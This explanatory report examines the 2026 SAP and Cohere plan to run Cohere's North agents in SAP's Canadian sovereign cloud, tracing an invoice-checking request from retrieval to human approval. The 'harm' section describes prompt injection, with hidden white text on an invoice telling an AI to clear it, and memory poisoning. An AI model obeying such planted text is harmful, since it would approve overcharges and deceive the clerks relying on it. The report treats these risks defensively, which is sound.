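# The SAP and Cohere partnership for sovereign AI in Canada

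## The companies, their products and the February 2026 announcement

On 10 February 2026 the German software company SAP and the Toronto AI company Cohere announced that they would bring Cohere's AI agents into a cloud service that SAP runs for Canadian organisations. The agents come from North, a Cohere platform for building software that looks up information and carries out tasks using an organisation's own data. SAP's subsidiary SAP Canada Inc. plans to add North to the cloud where it hosts customers' finance, purchasing and staff systems. SAP (2026) aimed the offer at the public sector, regulated industries and what it calls critical industries. These customers hold records that are too sensitive to send just anywhere.

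The two companies call the result "sovereign AI". The term roughly means AI whose data, operation, technology and governing law stay under the control of one country or customer, but it has no agreed precise definition. Hemmadi (2026), in *SAP rolling out ‘sovereign’ cloud service on Bell’s AI infrastructure*, noted on the day of the announcement that Ottawa was still defining technological sovereignty, while Canadian and foreign firms were already selling products under that label.

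### What the two companies sell

SAP mainly sells enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, in which an organisation keeps its finance, purchasing, staff and supply records. When a city hires a paving contractor, the purchase order, budget line, invoice and payment can all sit in one ERP system, so the clerk who approves the invoice can check that somebody ordered the work and that money remains to pay for it. SAP has sold business software for more than fifty years. In 2023 it said its customers accounted for 87 percent of global commerce, a figure that reflects the size of those customers rather than how much of their trade passes through SAP.

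SAP sells the federal government millions of dollars' worth of software each year, Hemmadi reported, but the government buys most of its cloud capacity (computing power and storage rented over a network) from the largest Silicon Valley firms. SAP offers a separate product line, SAP Sovereign Cloud, with local hosting, local staff and security controls specific to each country. It had already announced a Canadian version when, in September 2025, it added an option called On-Site, in which SAP operates the equipment inside a data centre that the customer owns or selects. The February 2026 announcement added North.

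Cohere started in Toronto in 2019. It has tried to set itself apart from OpenAI and Anthropic by building models for businesses and governments and focusing less on consumers, according to Digital Journal's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026). Its core products are large language models, AI systems that learn to read and write language from very large amounts of text. Alongside the article *Sovereign AI in Germany*, Cohere's website lists the three model families most relevant here: Command, which generates text; Embed, which represents the meaning of a passage as numbers; and Rerank, which improves search results.

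Embed, Rerank and Command work together. When a purchasing officer asks what a contract allows if the supplier delivers late, for example, Embed turns the question and the stored contract passages into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings. A search program then fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Rerank sorts these by relevance to the question, and Command writes an answer from the top passages. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, appeals to organisations because the answer can draw on private documents that the model never saw in training.

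An agent is a language model connected to other software so that it can act on what it finds. Command on its own can draft a reminder to a late supplier, while an agent could also find the late order, look up the penalty clause and queue the reminder for somebody to approve. Customers build and run such agents in North. The question of control becomes more pressing with agents, because a useful one has to read widely across an organisation's records and sometimes change them.

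Cohere has also been building closer ties to both Canada and Germany since its February announcement with SAP. In September 2026 it signed a merger agreement with the German AI company Aleph Alpha, subject to regulators' approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). The next month the federal government took a $1.6 billion stake in Cohere, part of a financing round that the company says could reach $7 billion (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere*).

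### Residency, and four kinds of sovereignty

Data residency is the requirement that an organisation store its data, and sometimes process it, in a given country. It is the easiest part of this subject to check, because the supplier can name the building that holds the data. Federal departments should give priority to computing facilities in Canada, or on Canadian government premises abroad, when they store sensitive electronic information, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. This covers information labelled Protected B or higher. Protected B applies to information whose disclosure could cause serious injury outside the national interest, such as much personal data.

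Sovereignty is wider. A federal white paper of 2018, in which the Government of Canada looked at the use of public clouds, already treated it as a separate matter from residency. SAP divides it into four, and since SAP is the one selling the service, its division is the natural one to hold it to. In SAP's *Digital sovereignty definition* the four kinds are roughly these:

- Data sovereignty means that the law of the country where the data originates governs how anyone stores, processes and protects it. Residency is only the start. SAP adds limits on access and automatic restrictions on cross-border transfers, including transfers of secondary data such as logs.
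- Operational sovereignty is about people: who may administer the system, maintain it and respond when it breaks. SAP wants approved staff, either local nationals or people from trusted countries, with security clearance where the work requires it.
- Technical sovereignty is about how engineers have built the thing. It takes in encryption, the separation of one customer's data from another's, and the control plane, which is the software that operators use to configure a cloud service and switch parts of it on and off. Independent auditors should be able to check all this.
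- Legal sovereignty is about whose courts and regulators can give orders. It depends on who owns the provider, what the contracts provide and how far the provider can limit foreign claims to access.

Suppose a provincial health ministry keeps its payroll on servers in Ontario, run by a company with its head office in another country. An administrator at head office can log in and read a salary file. Head office can also send out an update that stops the payroll system, by mistake or on purpose. A court in that country can order the company to produce copies of the files. The ministry has data residency, because its data sits in Ontario, but it lacks operational, technical and legal control.

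The federal government has made the legal part of this argument itself. In November 2025 CJME carried a Canadian Press story on a white paper for the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration. According to the white paper, Ottawa cannot keep full control over its data if the storage supplier is subject to another country's laws. The paper also states that neither storing data in Canada nor choosing a Canadian supplier guarantees that foreign courts lack jurisdiction. The point about Canadian suppliers makes the warning as relevant to Cohere as to SAP, since a Canadian company that does business abroad is subject to foreign law there.

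With AI, the location of the language model also matters, because an agent sends the model any data it has retrieved from the ERP system along with the user's question. A ministry could keep its whole database in Ontario and still send parts of it abroad every time an employee typed a request, if the model ran in another country. SAP's definition of sovereign AI therefore requires both training and inference (running a finished model on new input) to take place within approved regions.

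SAP's people do not always define the four kinds of sovereignty the same way, and the differences matter. An SAP executive told Computer Weekly that data sovereignty requires data and metadata to remain within the country or region, which is close to plain residency. According to SAPinsider, SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, defined it by who controls the data and has access to it. On its Canadian product page, SAP commits to storing data in local data centres "or approved countries". A Canadian buyer would want to know which of these will be in the contract. Klein also said that countries and regulators define the dimensions of sovereignty differently, which leaves companies unsure what they may deploy.

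A deeper disagreement is whether the supplier's nationality matters. SAP says a cloud can stay governable whatever the provider's nationality, as long as the right legal, operational and technical guardrails are in place. *Digital sovereignty* (2026), a short public explainer from Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, instead contrasts sovereignty with reliance on "foreign companies, foreign systems or foreign laws". The explainer is a plain-language page and not a purchasing rule, so it probably should not be taken literally, but a literal reading would exclude a German company's cloud even if only Canadians ran it. Even on a looser reading, the government's description of its goal does not obviously include foreign suppliers such as SAP.

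### The partnership from 2023 to 2025

SAP invested in Cohere before it began distributing Cohere's products. In July 2023 SAP announced direct investments in Aleph Alpha, Anthropic and Cohere, without disclosing the amounts. The figure of more than US$1 billion in the announcement's headline refers to a separate commitment by Sapphire Ventures, a venture capital firm that SAP backs, to invest in AI startups generally. SAP described Cohere at the time as headquartered in San Francisco and Toronto, and noted that customers could run its technology with a cloud provider of their choice or on their own premises. A sovereign service needs this option because its model must be able to run outside the model maker's own data centres.

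In a May 2025 article, Walter Sun, SAP's head of AI, wrote that SAP planned to add Cohere's models to its generative AI hub, the part of its AI service where customers can choose among models from SAP and other makers. Rerank would come first, and SAP spoke of extending its evaluations to Command and Embed, which were at an earlier stage. SAP also planned to be among the first partners to offer a Cohere reasoning model that had not yet been released. Sun's examples of customer uses included searching policy manuals in several languages and analysing long financial disclosures. He did not mention North.

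North entered the partnership in November 2025, when SAP launched EU AI Cloud, its collection of AI and cloud services for European customers with strict rules about where data may go. Cohere was one of several partners, including Mistral AI and OpenAI. Customers could run the service in SAP's European data centres, on their own sites, on selected hyperscalers (the very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) or, in Germany, on Delos, a public-sector cloud. SAP promised independence from US hyperscalers but also offered hyperscalers as an option, so the degree of sovereignty would depend on what a customer picked.

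Both companies described North's availability on SAP's systems as still to come. SAP said Cohere's North "will be integrated" into SAP Business Technology Platform (SAP BTP), the layer that connects and extends SAP's business applications. In a statement that TechDefused's *Cohere and SAP plan to deliver sovereign AI solutions in Europe* reproduces, Cohere said the two companies "plan to make" North available on SAP's cloud infrastructure and on SAP BTP.

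### What SAP wrote in February 2026

Three months later, SAP and Cohere gave a different account, writing that the Canadian project "builds on our previous integration" of Cohere's models and North into EU AI Cloud and SAP BTP. Readers would infer that North was already working in Europe and that Canada was getting a tested product.

SAP's own links do not support this. In the online version, SAP linked that sentence to the launch of EU AI Cloud in November 2025 and to the article of May 2025. The November page describes North in the future tense, and the May page does not mention North.

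A more charitable reading is that SAP finished the European work between November and February without announcing it, though it would then be odd to link to the plan and not to the result. Another is that the announcement uses "integration" loosely, to mean an agreement to integrate. The claim is also stronger for the models than for the platform. Cohere's statement on Europe says the earlier partnership "brought" its generative and search models to users of SAP's business software, so some Cohere technology had probably reached SAP customers by February 2026. For North, the public record up to that date contains only intentions. The companies had also by then announced an "expanded" partnership three times in nine months, which is a reason to check what customers could newly use each time.

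The Canadian commitment is modest. SAP Canada "plans to integrate" North's agentic capabilities into its sovereign ERP cloud. Other statements in the announcement use the present tense. In the next sentence, SAP wrote that this "creates a complete Sovereign AI Layer", and Cathy Tough, who runs SAP Canada, said that "we are removing the operational burden for our customers". The headline describes the two companies as launching sovereign AI solutions. This is common in press releases and not sinister, but the sentence about the plan is the one to rely on, because it is the only one that describes what SAP Canada will actually do.

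SAP made a bolder promise about control, offering customers "absolute control over their most sensitive data". Its own definition of digital sovereignty requires only the ability to retain "meaningful control", which is more believable for a service in which one company supplies the model, another runs the cloud, and the customer runs neither. SAP's more specific promises were data residency, operational control, elevated security standards and a cloud "fully operated in Canada". Of the four kinds of sovereignty, SAP promised the operational kind directly. For data, it promised residency and gave a general assurance that data stays sovereign, and for technology it mentioned only security. It said nothing specific about legal sovereignty and did not discuss courts, ownership or foreign orders for data, although it calls the offer "full-stack" and its own definition of full-stack sovereignty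 includes the legal kind.

SAP and Cohere also left out most of what a buyer would need in order to compare the service with another one:

- They gave no price, and no indication of whether customers would pay per user, per task or as part of an existing SAP contract.
- They gave no launch date, not even a quarter or a year.
- They named no customer, neither a buyer nor an organisation that was trying the service out.
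- They did not specify which versions of North or of the underlying models SAP would install. Versions matter because Cohere keeps replacing them. The company now advertises North 2, with more than fifteen new features, and a sovereign cloud can easily lag behind the ordinary product if somebody has to approve each update.
- They did not identify the data centre, or even the type of hosting.

The missing site is the most consequential of these omissions. SAP's product page lists two ways to get its sovereign cloud in Canada. One is on a hyperscaler, where an outside cloud company, quite possibly an American one, owns the machines. The other is On-Site, where SAP operates the infrastructure in a building the customer chooses. The choice affects who has physical access to the equipment and whose laws apply to it, and the February wording is consistent with both. On the same day, SAP announced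 a plan with Bell Canada to sell its sovereign cloud on Bell's AI infrastructure, but the Cohere release does not mention Bell.

### The survey figures

SAP and Cohere ended their argument by citing a recent SAP report, which they did not name. They wrote that it had found that 71 percent of organisations rely on data for investment decisions and that 75 percent see incomplete data as a significant challenge. The figures match a study that SAP commissioned from the research firm Oxford Economics, which surveyed 1,600 business leaders in Australia, Brazil, China, Germany, India, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but none in Canada.

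SAP's *UK business investment in AI to rise by 40% on average* (2025) describes the survey method. Oxford Economics ran the survey online in July and August 2025. The respondents were directors or higher, half of them in firms of 500 to 1,500 employees and half in larger ones. The percentages are therefore based on what senior managers think about their own companies, and nobody inspected the companies' data.

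The Toronto release also seems to change the meaning of the 71 percent figure. According to heise online's *Study*, a news report on the survey, 71 percent of the companies consider data critical for AI investments. The German consultancy IBsolution uses nearly the same wording, describing data as critical for decisions about investing in AI. Both descriptions concern what AI projects need, whereas the release's "rely on data for investment decisions" suggests that companies consult data before they invest in anything. Both accounts are second-hand, and heise gets another figure wrong (it has 79 percent of companies already reporting positive returns, where SAP's summary has 79 percent expecting them), but they agree with each other and differ from the release. The release reports the 75 percent figure more accurately, although the original answer was "incomplete or inconsistent" data.

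Even with the wording restored, the figures would not support the case for the product. Oxford Economics asked companies about the state of their data months before SAP and Cohere announced the Canadian service, and the results do not compare firms that use North with firms that do not. The survey covered businesses, while the release lists the public sector first among its customers. In the same study, 64 percent of businesses called their data ready enough to support AI adoption. SAP published that result in its own summary, and it fits badly with the urgency of the February text.

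The step from the problem to the remedy is also weak. SAP argued that AI inside its core applications helps customers overcome data fragmentation, but fragmentation is a different problem from incompleteness, and the survey measured it separately, with 68 percent naming data silos as a hurdle. An agent that can read purchasing and finance records together might save someone from searching two systems, but North cannot look up a delivery date that a department never recorded. The 2026 edition of the research, SAP's *Business Value of AI Is Spiking*, does include Canada and covers 2,600 leaders in thirteen countries.

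## How Cohere's software would work inside SAP's business systems

SAP and Cohere have published no technical design for the Canadian service, but Cohere describes how North works in general, and SAP describes how outside agents may access its business software. These descriptions cover most of the path a request would take, but leave gaps where the two products would connect.

Suppose a provincial agency orders 400 air filters at $25 each. The warehouse receives and records only 380, but the supplier sends an invoice for all 400, or $10,000. The agency owes $9,500 for the filters it received, so the invoice is $500 too high. A clerk in accounts payable opens North and asks whether to pay it.

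Accountants call this comparison of order, receipt and invoice a three-way match. SAP's ERP software could do it long before language models were added, and it can automatically block an invoice when the billed quantity exceeds the received quantity by more than a set tolerance. The agent therefore adds very little by calculating the difference. Clerks have to spend time finding out why the delivery was short, what the contract allows in that case and whether a colleague has already written to the supplier. Most of that information is in contracts, delivery notes and emails.

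### One invoice, from request to log

North must first identify the user. Administrators set roles and permissions in its management console, North Admin, which connects to the organisation's existing identity system. These controls determine which models the user may use, and where. *Cohere's North 2 puts AI agents on a budget* (Kerner, 2026) describes them for the version that Cohere released in October 2026.

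They do not determine what the agent may do once it reaches SAP, and the Canadian design can only be inferred on this point. The agent could use the clerk's own SAP permissions, or it could use an SAP account shared by every clerk. Using the clerk's permissions is safer because the ERP system would then block the agent from anything the clerk isn't allowed to do. With a shared account, someone who isn't allowed to open payroll files could get their contents by asking the agent, if that account has access to them.

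North then searches for documents, using Cohere's Command models together with its search system, Compass, according to TechBriefly (2025). Embed, which represents text as lists of numbers called vectors, again finds the passages, and Rerank sorts them. Cohere replaced both models in the autumn of 2026. *Embed 5* comes in two versions, one more accurate and the other faster and cheaper, which can search the same index. An agency could therefore process its contracts once with the more accurate version and use the cheaper one for everyday questions.

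The new Rerank 5 matters more for the invoice because it can pick out the relevant passages inside a long document. The agent could send Command only the clause on short deliveries and leave out the other sixty pages of the contract. Cohere has made Rerank 5 available to all North users. It also gives each result a score that is roughly the probability that the document is useful. *Cohere 推出 Rerank 5 重排模型* (李, 2026), a Chinese trade report, gives a recommended cut-off of about 0.5 for the more accurate version. If nothing in the agency's files scores above that, the agent can tell the clerk that it found nothing, instead of basing an answer on an irrelevant contract.

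The same report describes a test of agents that search for answers. Compared with plain keyword search, Cohere's combination sent up to 41 percent less text to the language model and raised the share of correct answers from 39 to 52 percent.

A sensible design would have the agent look up the exact purchase order in the ERP system and use vector search only for contracts and correspondence. Vector search is the wrong tool for finding an order because two order numbers that differ by one digit can produce nearly identical vectors but refer to different purchases.

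Command then has to plan the work, which it does inside a harness. Cohere's *Agent Harness* describes this, roughly, as a program that coordinates the model's tools and tracks a task's progress. The model proposes a step, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes another. For the filters, the steps might be to fetch the order, all its receipts and the invoice, then compare the quantities, look for an explanation and draft a payment hold. *Cohere unveils North 2 AI agent platform with rebuilt orchestration* (Riley, 2026) reports that the new harness works through such tasks on its own and brings in a person for steps that need sign-off.

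To fetch the order, North has to call SAP's software through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that one program accepts from another. SAP tightened its API rules on 27 April 2026. Autonomous agents may now use its APIs only through an architecture that SAP endorses, according to a slide deck summarising the policy for customers (SAP, 2026). One endorsed route uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to data and software. SAP's MCP Gateway turns existing SAP functions into tools that an agent can call.

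Constellation Research's *Cohere North generally available* lists the ability to work with any MCP server among North's features, so North should be able to connect to the gateway. North would send the gateway a short structured message that names a tool, such as one for fetching goods receipts, and gives the order number. The gateway would check the agent's credentials, translate the message into an ordinary SAP call and send back the records. This is the best-supported guess about how the Canadian service would work, since each company documents its own side of the connection. However, none of the ready-made connectors that Riley lists for North 2 is for SAP. They cover Slack, GitHub and two Microsoft file services, with financial data providers to follow. SAP might also build a more direct connection, since it would be running both products.

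After retrieving the records, the agent subtracts 380 from 400 to get 20 filters, which cost $500 at $25 each. Ordinary code should do this calculation because a language model occasionally gives a different answer. The model can then draft a proposed hold, with the reason for it and links to the order, receipt and invoice.

A person decides what to do with the draft. North's "autonomy policies", as Cohere calls them, limit agents to authorised actions and send critical decisions to a human. For some tasks, such as sending an email, the user must first approve the action in a pop-up window, according to BetaKit's *Cohere pitches security and productivity with general release of North*. Whether a payment hold counts as critical in the Canadian service would presumably depend on how the customer or SAP configures it. The clerk could hold the whole $10,000, or pay $9,500 and dispute the rest,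 and the better option may depend on how badly the agency needs the other 20 filters.

Finally, both systems keep records. Cohere advertises audit-ready logs and full data traceability in *Power workplace productivity*, and SAP's gateway logs and traces what agents call. An auditor would need to join the two sets of records to show that the clerk's question led to the request for a receipt and then to the hold. Neither company has described a shared identifier that would make this easy.

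SAP also sells AI Agent Hub, an inventory of an organisation's agents from any vendor. SAP's guide to its 2026 Sapphire conference announcements describes detailed tracing of individual sessions "for all SAP agents" (SAP, 2026). North might therefore appear in the inventory without the step-by-step record that SAP's own agents would have.

### Where the process could cause harm

The most common failure is probably a wrong match. Suppose the missing 20 filters arrived two days late and the warehouse entered them as a second receipt. An agent that reads only the first receipt will propose withholding $500 that the agency owes. Or the warehouse may have counted boxes while the purchasing office counted filters. It is worse for the agency if the agent uses a receipt from another order for 400 filters, because it will then recommend paying for goods that never arrived.

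As a control, the software should fetch every receipt by order number and line, convert units in code, and show the clerk the source records beside the draft. TechBriefly reported that North's answers come with citations and a written account of the model's reasoning. The citations are more useful because the clerk can check the answer against the receipt, whereas a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

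Clean records also help agents answer correctly. Kerner cites a July 2026 survey in which 68 percent of enterprises had, in the previous six months, traced an agent's confidently wrong answer to missing or inconsistent business context.

Excessive permissions let an agent do more damage when it makes a mistake. An agent that checks invoices needs to read orders, receipts and invoices and to draft holds. It does not need to release payments or change a supplier's bank details, but an account set up in a hurry may allow both. With SAP's gateway, developers register an agent and receive credentials with a limited scope, and the customer chooses which operations to expose as tools. The agency could offer a tool that drafts a hold but not one that releases a payment. North's autonomy policies would also limit these actions, but SAP's limit is stronger because it still works if an administrator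 configures North badly.

Read permissions are harder to get right. When a search system copies documents into its index, it must also copy the rules about who may open them and keep those rules up to date. Otherwise, the system could show a clerk a passage from a personnel file the clerk isn't allowed to open. Cohere describes access controls for North in general, but neither company has explained how they would apply to records copied out of SAP.

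An agent reads documents that outsiders wrote, and a language model cannot always separate the information in a document from instructions hidden in it. Security researchers call the use of such hidden instructions prompt injection. For example, a dishonest supplier could add a line to an invoice, in white text on a white background, telling any AI system that a supervisor has confirmed the full delivery and that the system should clear the invoice. North 2 scans for prompt injection, and administrators can apply the scanning to each agent separately.

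Such scanners miss some attacks, so permissions matter too. Hidden text cannot make an agent release a payment if the agent has no tool for doing so, but it might still make the agent report a clean match. The ERP system's old three-way match protects against this because it compares two recorded quantities and does not use the wording of the invoice. An agency therefore has good reason to keep its existing checks switched on when it adds an agent.

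Hostile text can also reach agents through North 2's new memory. Agents keep context between sessions and can draw on libraries shared across the organisation. A supplier's false statement that an agent stores as fact could affect an invoice months later, when nobody remembers its source. Customers would need a way to inspect and delete what their agents have saved.

Human approval is the last control for all of these failures, and it weakens as the number of drafts grows. A clerk who has approved ninety-nine correct holds will probably not open the receipt for the hundredth. SAP's customers might do better to have people check fewer cases properly, focusing on large or unusual ones.

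### Joule, SAP's own assistant

SAP already sells an assistant, Joule, for this kind of work. Users describe what they want in ordinary language, and Joule passes the task to assistants organised by business function, which coordinate more specialised agents. One of these assistants, the Invoicing Assistant, is meant to take over much of the accounts payable work, and SAP planned to make it generally available in June 2026. A customer whose only problem was the filter invoice might not need North.

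Joule and North overlap more than their marketing suggests. Joule starts with SAP's own data and processes, and SAP is extending it to other companies' systems. North starts with the documents and messages spread across an organisation, and Cohere is extending it to business processes. Joule should be better at interpreting how an SAP system stores a partial delivery, and North at finding the email in which the supplier promised to send the rest. North also has a clear advantage in where it can run, because Cohere's *North 2* offers cloud, on-premises and air-gapped installations (the last have no connection to outside networks).

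The models differ too. SAP and Anthropic plan to make Anthropic's Claude a primary reasoning model for Joule and its agents. Anthropic does not give customers Claude's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so a customer could not run Claude on an isolated system. Joule would need another model in a strictly Canadian installation, which may be one of SAP's better reasons for wanting North there. This does not fully explain the choice, because Cohere (2025) announced in May 2025 that SAP would build Cohere's models into SAP's own business applications. SAP could therefore, in principle, run its own agents on Cohere's Command models without North.

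Connecting the two assistants depends on a second open standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different makers pass tasks to one another. With MCP, North would fetch the goods receipt itself, whereas with A2A it would send a Joule agent a request to check whether the invoice matched, and the Joule agent would read the ERP records and reply. This keeps outside software further from the data, but two models then have to interpret the request, and either can misinterpret it. SAP planned a fourth-quarter 2026 release for the features that let outside agents call on Joule agents.

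Accounts differ on whether SAP's rules let an outside agent avoid Joule. Techzine (2026) reported that SAP would let agents in only by A2A through Joule. The research firm Forrester took a similar view in *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026). According to SAP's slides on the policy, however, customers can use any third-party AI platform that connects through an endorsed architecture, such as A2A or MCP. The user group ASUG (2026) also lists the MCP Gateway as a separate route. The slides and ASUG's summary are probably the better guide, since the slides come from SAP and the summary postdates the start of enforcement in June. If so, North can reach SAP data without Joule, although SAP still controls the gateway.

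SAP and Cohere do not appear to have shown North and Joule working together. In the Sapphire guide, SAP lists North and a similar product from the French company Mistral as AI platforms that customers can choose from in their region. Each comes with its own assistant and agents. They seem to be alternatives to Joule for customers with strict rules about location, and some clerks may end up with two assistants on their screens.

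### Running the model on the host's machines

The filter order and the contract clause go to the machines that run the model, so an agency that wants to keep that data under its control has to control those machines too.

Cohere offers private deployment, in which it supplies its models in software containers (packages that include what a program needs to run) and the customer or its host runs them on its own servers. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* states that data never leaves the customer's environment and that the customer can cut the model off from outside networks entirely. Programmers have little to change. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment Usage*, they point their software at the private installation's address instead of Cohere's and leave blank the key that the software would otherwise send to Cohere.

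The servers can be on the customer's premises or in a private section of a commercial cloud. Cohere concedes that the cloud option gives "similar yet somewhat less rigorous protection". Both options mainly keep data private from Cohere. Whoever operates the servers could still, in principle, read prompts in memory or in log files. In the Canadian service, that would be SAP or a hosting partner, so an agency would be trusting their staff instead of Cohere's.

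Buying North doesn't guarantee a private model either. Customers can also run North on Model Vault, Cohere's managed service, or connect it to other companies' models. If an administrator picked an outside model that runs abroad, the filter contract would be sent abroad with the next question. Administrators can use North Admin to restrict which models are available, and a cautious buyer would want that restriction in the purchase contract as well as in the settings.

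The main practical obstacle is memory. A model's weights have to fit in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation, and the basic estimate is simple:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one of the learned numbers. Command A+, which Cohere released in May 2026, has 218 billion of them, according to Cohere. Stored at 16 bits, or two bytes, each, they take up 436 gigabytes (GB). Engineers can shrink this by quantisation, which stores each number less precisely. Cohere publishes the minimum number of GPUs for three versions of the model, and Cohere describes the differences in benchmark quality between them as negligible. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory, which gives these figures:

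| Precision | Bytes per parameter | Weights | Minimum H100s | Their total memory | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2 | 436 GB | 8 | 640 GB | 204 GB |
| 8-bit | 1 | 218 GB | 4 | 320 GB | 102 GB |
| 4-bit | 0.5 | 109 GB | 2 | 160 GB | 51 GB |

The real 4-bit figure will be somewhat higher, because quantised models also store scaling factors and often keep some layers at higher precision.

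Command A+ is a "mixture of experts" model, which means that it uses only about 25 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of one) it processes. This makes it faster and cheaper to run than its size suggests. It does not reduce the memory needed to hold the parameters, since the next token may use different ones.

Most of the leftover memory holds the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text the model is processing. The cache grows with the length of each request and the number of people using the model at once. Cohere's specifications are not enough to determine its size for Command A+, but a typical design gives a rough idea. A model with 64 layers that each store 2,048 two-byte numbers per token needs about 0.26 megabytes of cache per token. An invoice query with 5,000 tokens of documents would then take about 1.3 GB, so 51 GB would hold a few dozen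 such queries at once. A single request that filled the 128,000-token input limit would take about 34 GB. Many newer models need less because some of their layers store results for only the most recent text.

The serving software also takes some memory, and so do Embed and Rerank if they run on the same chips. A department that cannot tolerate an outage will want a second set of machines. Two H100s are therefore enough to run and test the model, but a busy finance office would need more.

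### How well the models perform

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines results on reasoning, knowledge, coding and agent work into one Intelligence Index. Its *Cohere launches open weights model Command A+* (2026) gave Command A+ 37 points, level with Anthropic's small model Claude 4.5 Haiku. Its later page, *Command A+*, lists only 6 points. The lower score probably comes from a harder scale in a newer version of the index, and almost certainly not from a decline in the model. LabIndex, a site that collects model scores, attributes the 37 to version 4.0 of the index.

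Command A+ is best compared with other models on the current scale, where the median score for open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) of similar size is 23. This puts Command A+ well behind other models that an organisation could host itself. The strongest proprietary models of late 2026 are even further ahead.

Its results on particular tests are more mixed:

- On τ²-Bench Telecom, an agent deals with a simulated phone customer, following company rules and using software tools to fix the problem. Command A+ scored 85 percent, up from 37 percent for Cohere's previous generation, VentureBeat reported. Of the tests here, this one is closest to the invoice task.
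- Terminal-Bench Hard gives an agent difficult jobs to do through a computer's command line. The score rose from 3 to 25 percent, which still means that the model failed three-quarters of them.
- AA-Omniscience asks factual questions without letting the model look anything up, and it rewards a model for declining when it does not know. Command A+ answered only 9 percent correctly. But when it lacked the right answer, it held back 86 percent of the time, the best rate of any model at its release. Out of 100 questions, that works out at about 9 right answers, 13 wrong ones and 78 refusals.

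The last result is more encouraging for an accounts office than it looks. The agent should be reading the quantity of filters from a receipt and does not need to recall facts about the world, so a model with little factual knowledge that indicates when it lacks an answer is a reasonable choice. However, the test does not show whether the model would misread a receipt.

Cohere is much stronger in search. Rerank 5 Pro came first on 39 of the 46 sets of test questions in the company's comparison, according to 李. On BRIGHT, a test in which finding the right document takes some reasoning, it scored 82.2, 12.4 points better than its predecessor. For a product that depends on finding the right clause in the right contract, search quality may matter as much as the language model's general ranking.

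SAP and Cohere do not appear to have published any measured results for North on ERP tasks, and Cohere gave no performance benchmarks for North 2. Paul Teyssier, Cohere's vice-president for AI products, told Kerner that applications are harder to benchmark than models and that the company was working on data it could share. That is partly true, but an agency could run a decent test itself with a thousand old invoices whose correct outcomes it already knows. It could add some errors and hostile instructions, then count how many invoices the software wrongly held and how many overcharges it missed.

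### What a customer trades for a model it can host

A customer that hosts Command A+ itself controls its prompts and which version of the model it uses. Cohere released the weights under the permissive open-source Apache 2.0 licence, so a customer can keep running the same model after Cohere moves on to another. This is useful in accounting, where an auditor may want to know why the software treated two similar invoices differently. The customer also knows what its hardware costs, although it pays for the GPUs even when they are idle.

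The tradeoff is weaker performance on hard tasks. A modest model can easily fetch three records and compare two numbers, especially if ordinary code does the arithmetic. But a stronger model is more likely to keep track of the facts in something like a two-year supplier dispute with partial credits, amended contracts and contradictory emails. The hosted model's knowledge also becomes outdated. Command A+ has a knowledge cut-off of April 2025, according to Cohere, so it has to get later changes in tax or purchasing rules from the agency's documents.

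North makes the choice less final because customers can run other models in it. An agency could keep sensitive work on a local model and send harmless questions to a stronger one elsewhere, as long as someone classifies the questions correctly. It could also replace Command with a better open model that it hosts itself. However, VentureBeat's examples of open models that beat Command A+ on agentic coding and general ability come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai. Running one on a server in Ontario would keep the prompts in Ontario, but a government that buys "sovereign AI" may not want to use a Chinese model to process its invoices.

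## Where the Canadian service runs and who operates it

SAP lists two options for Canada. Even if both keep a prompt on a server in Ontario, they differ in who owns that server and who can log in to it. With the hyperscaler option, SAP installs and runs its software on a cloud company's machines. With On-Site, SAP provides and manages everything from the hardware up, in a building the customer chooses.

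### Canada's two options and Europe's longer list

European customers have another option, SAP Cloud Infrastructure, through which SAP rents out computing power and storage much as Amazon and Microsoft do. SAP built the platform from open-source software and runs it itself. In Germany, it runs in data centres that SAP owns in Walldorf and St. Leon-Rot, with three independent zones connected by SAP's own fibre. This platform is the basis for SAP's claim that AI models in its EU AI Cloud are independent of US hyperscalers.

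Some European countries also have national platforms, where a local company owns and operates the cloud. Germany's Delos does this using a hyperscaler's technology. In France, Bleu hosts SAP's software, and its chief executive told E3 Magazine that the platform protects customers from non-European laws that apply across borders.

SAP lists neither a national platform nor its own data centres for Canada. However, On-Site includes SAP Cloud Infrastructure, so a Canadian customer can get the software behind the European claim by having SAP install it in a Canadian building. The customer would not automatically get three zones. If a ministry ran its whole system in one building, a flood there would stop the service, and protecting against that would mean paying for a second set of machines elsewhere.

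SAP has said that SAP Cloud Infrastructure meets its requirements for all four kinds of sovereignty. It did not say the same about the hyperscaler option, which it recommends for adding capacity quickly. One of the sovereignty requirements is that the provider be based locally or in an approved country, but SAP did not name the approved countries. A Canadian buyer would need to know whether the United States is one of them.

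### Which hyperscaler hosts the service

SAP's public descriptions of the Canadian service do not name a hyperscaler, but the dates suggest that it uses one. SAP made the service generally available in March 2025 (SAP, 2025). A federal security assessment of it finished that July, according to SAP, before SAP launched On-Site in September. The assessed service was therefore probably not On-Site, and the only other option on SAP's list is a hyperscaler. SAP could have used a rented Canadian data centre at the time, but it has not mentioned one.

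Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the most likely host. In January 2024, the same federal scheme finished assessing the AWS-hosted version of SAP Data Custodian, which includes SAP's system for managing encryption keys (SAP, 2024). SAP also named AWS in London as the data-centre provider for its British sovereign cloud (SAP, 2024).

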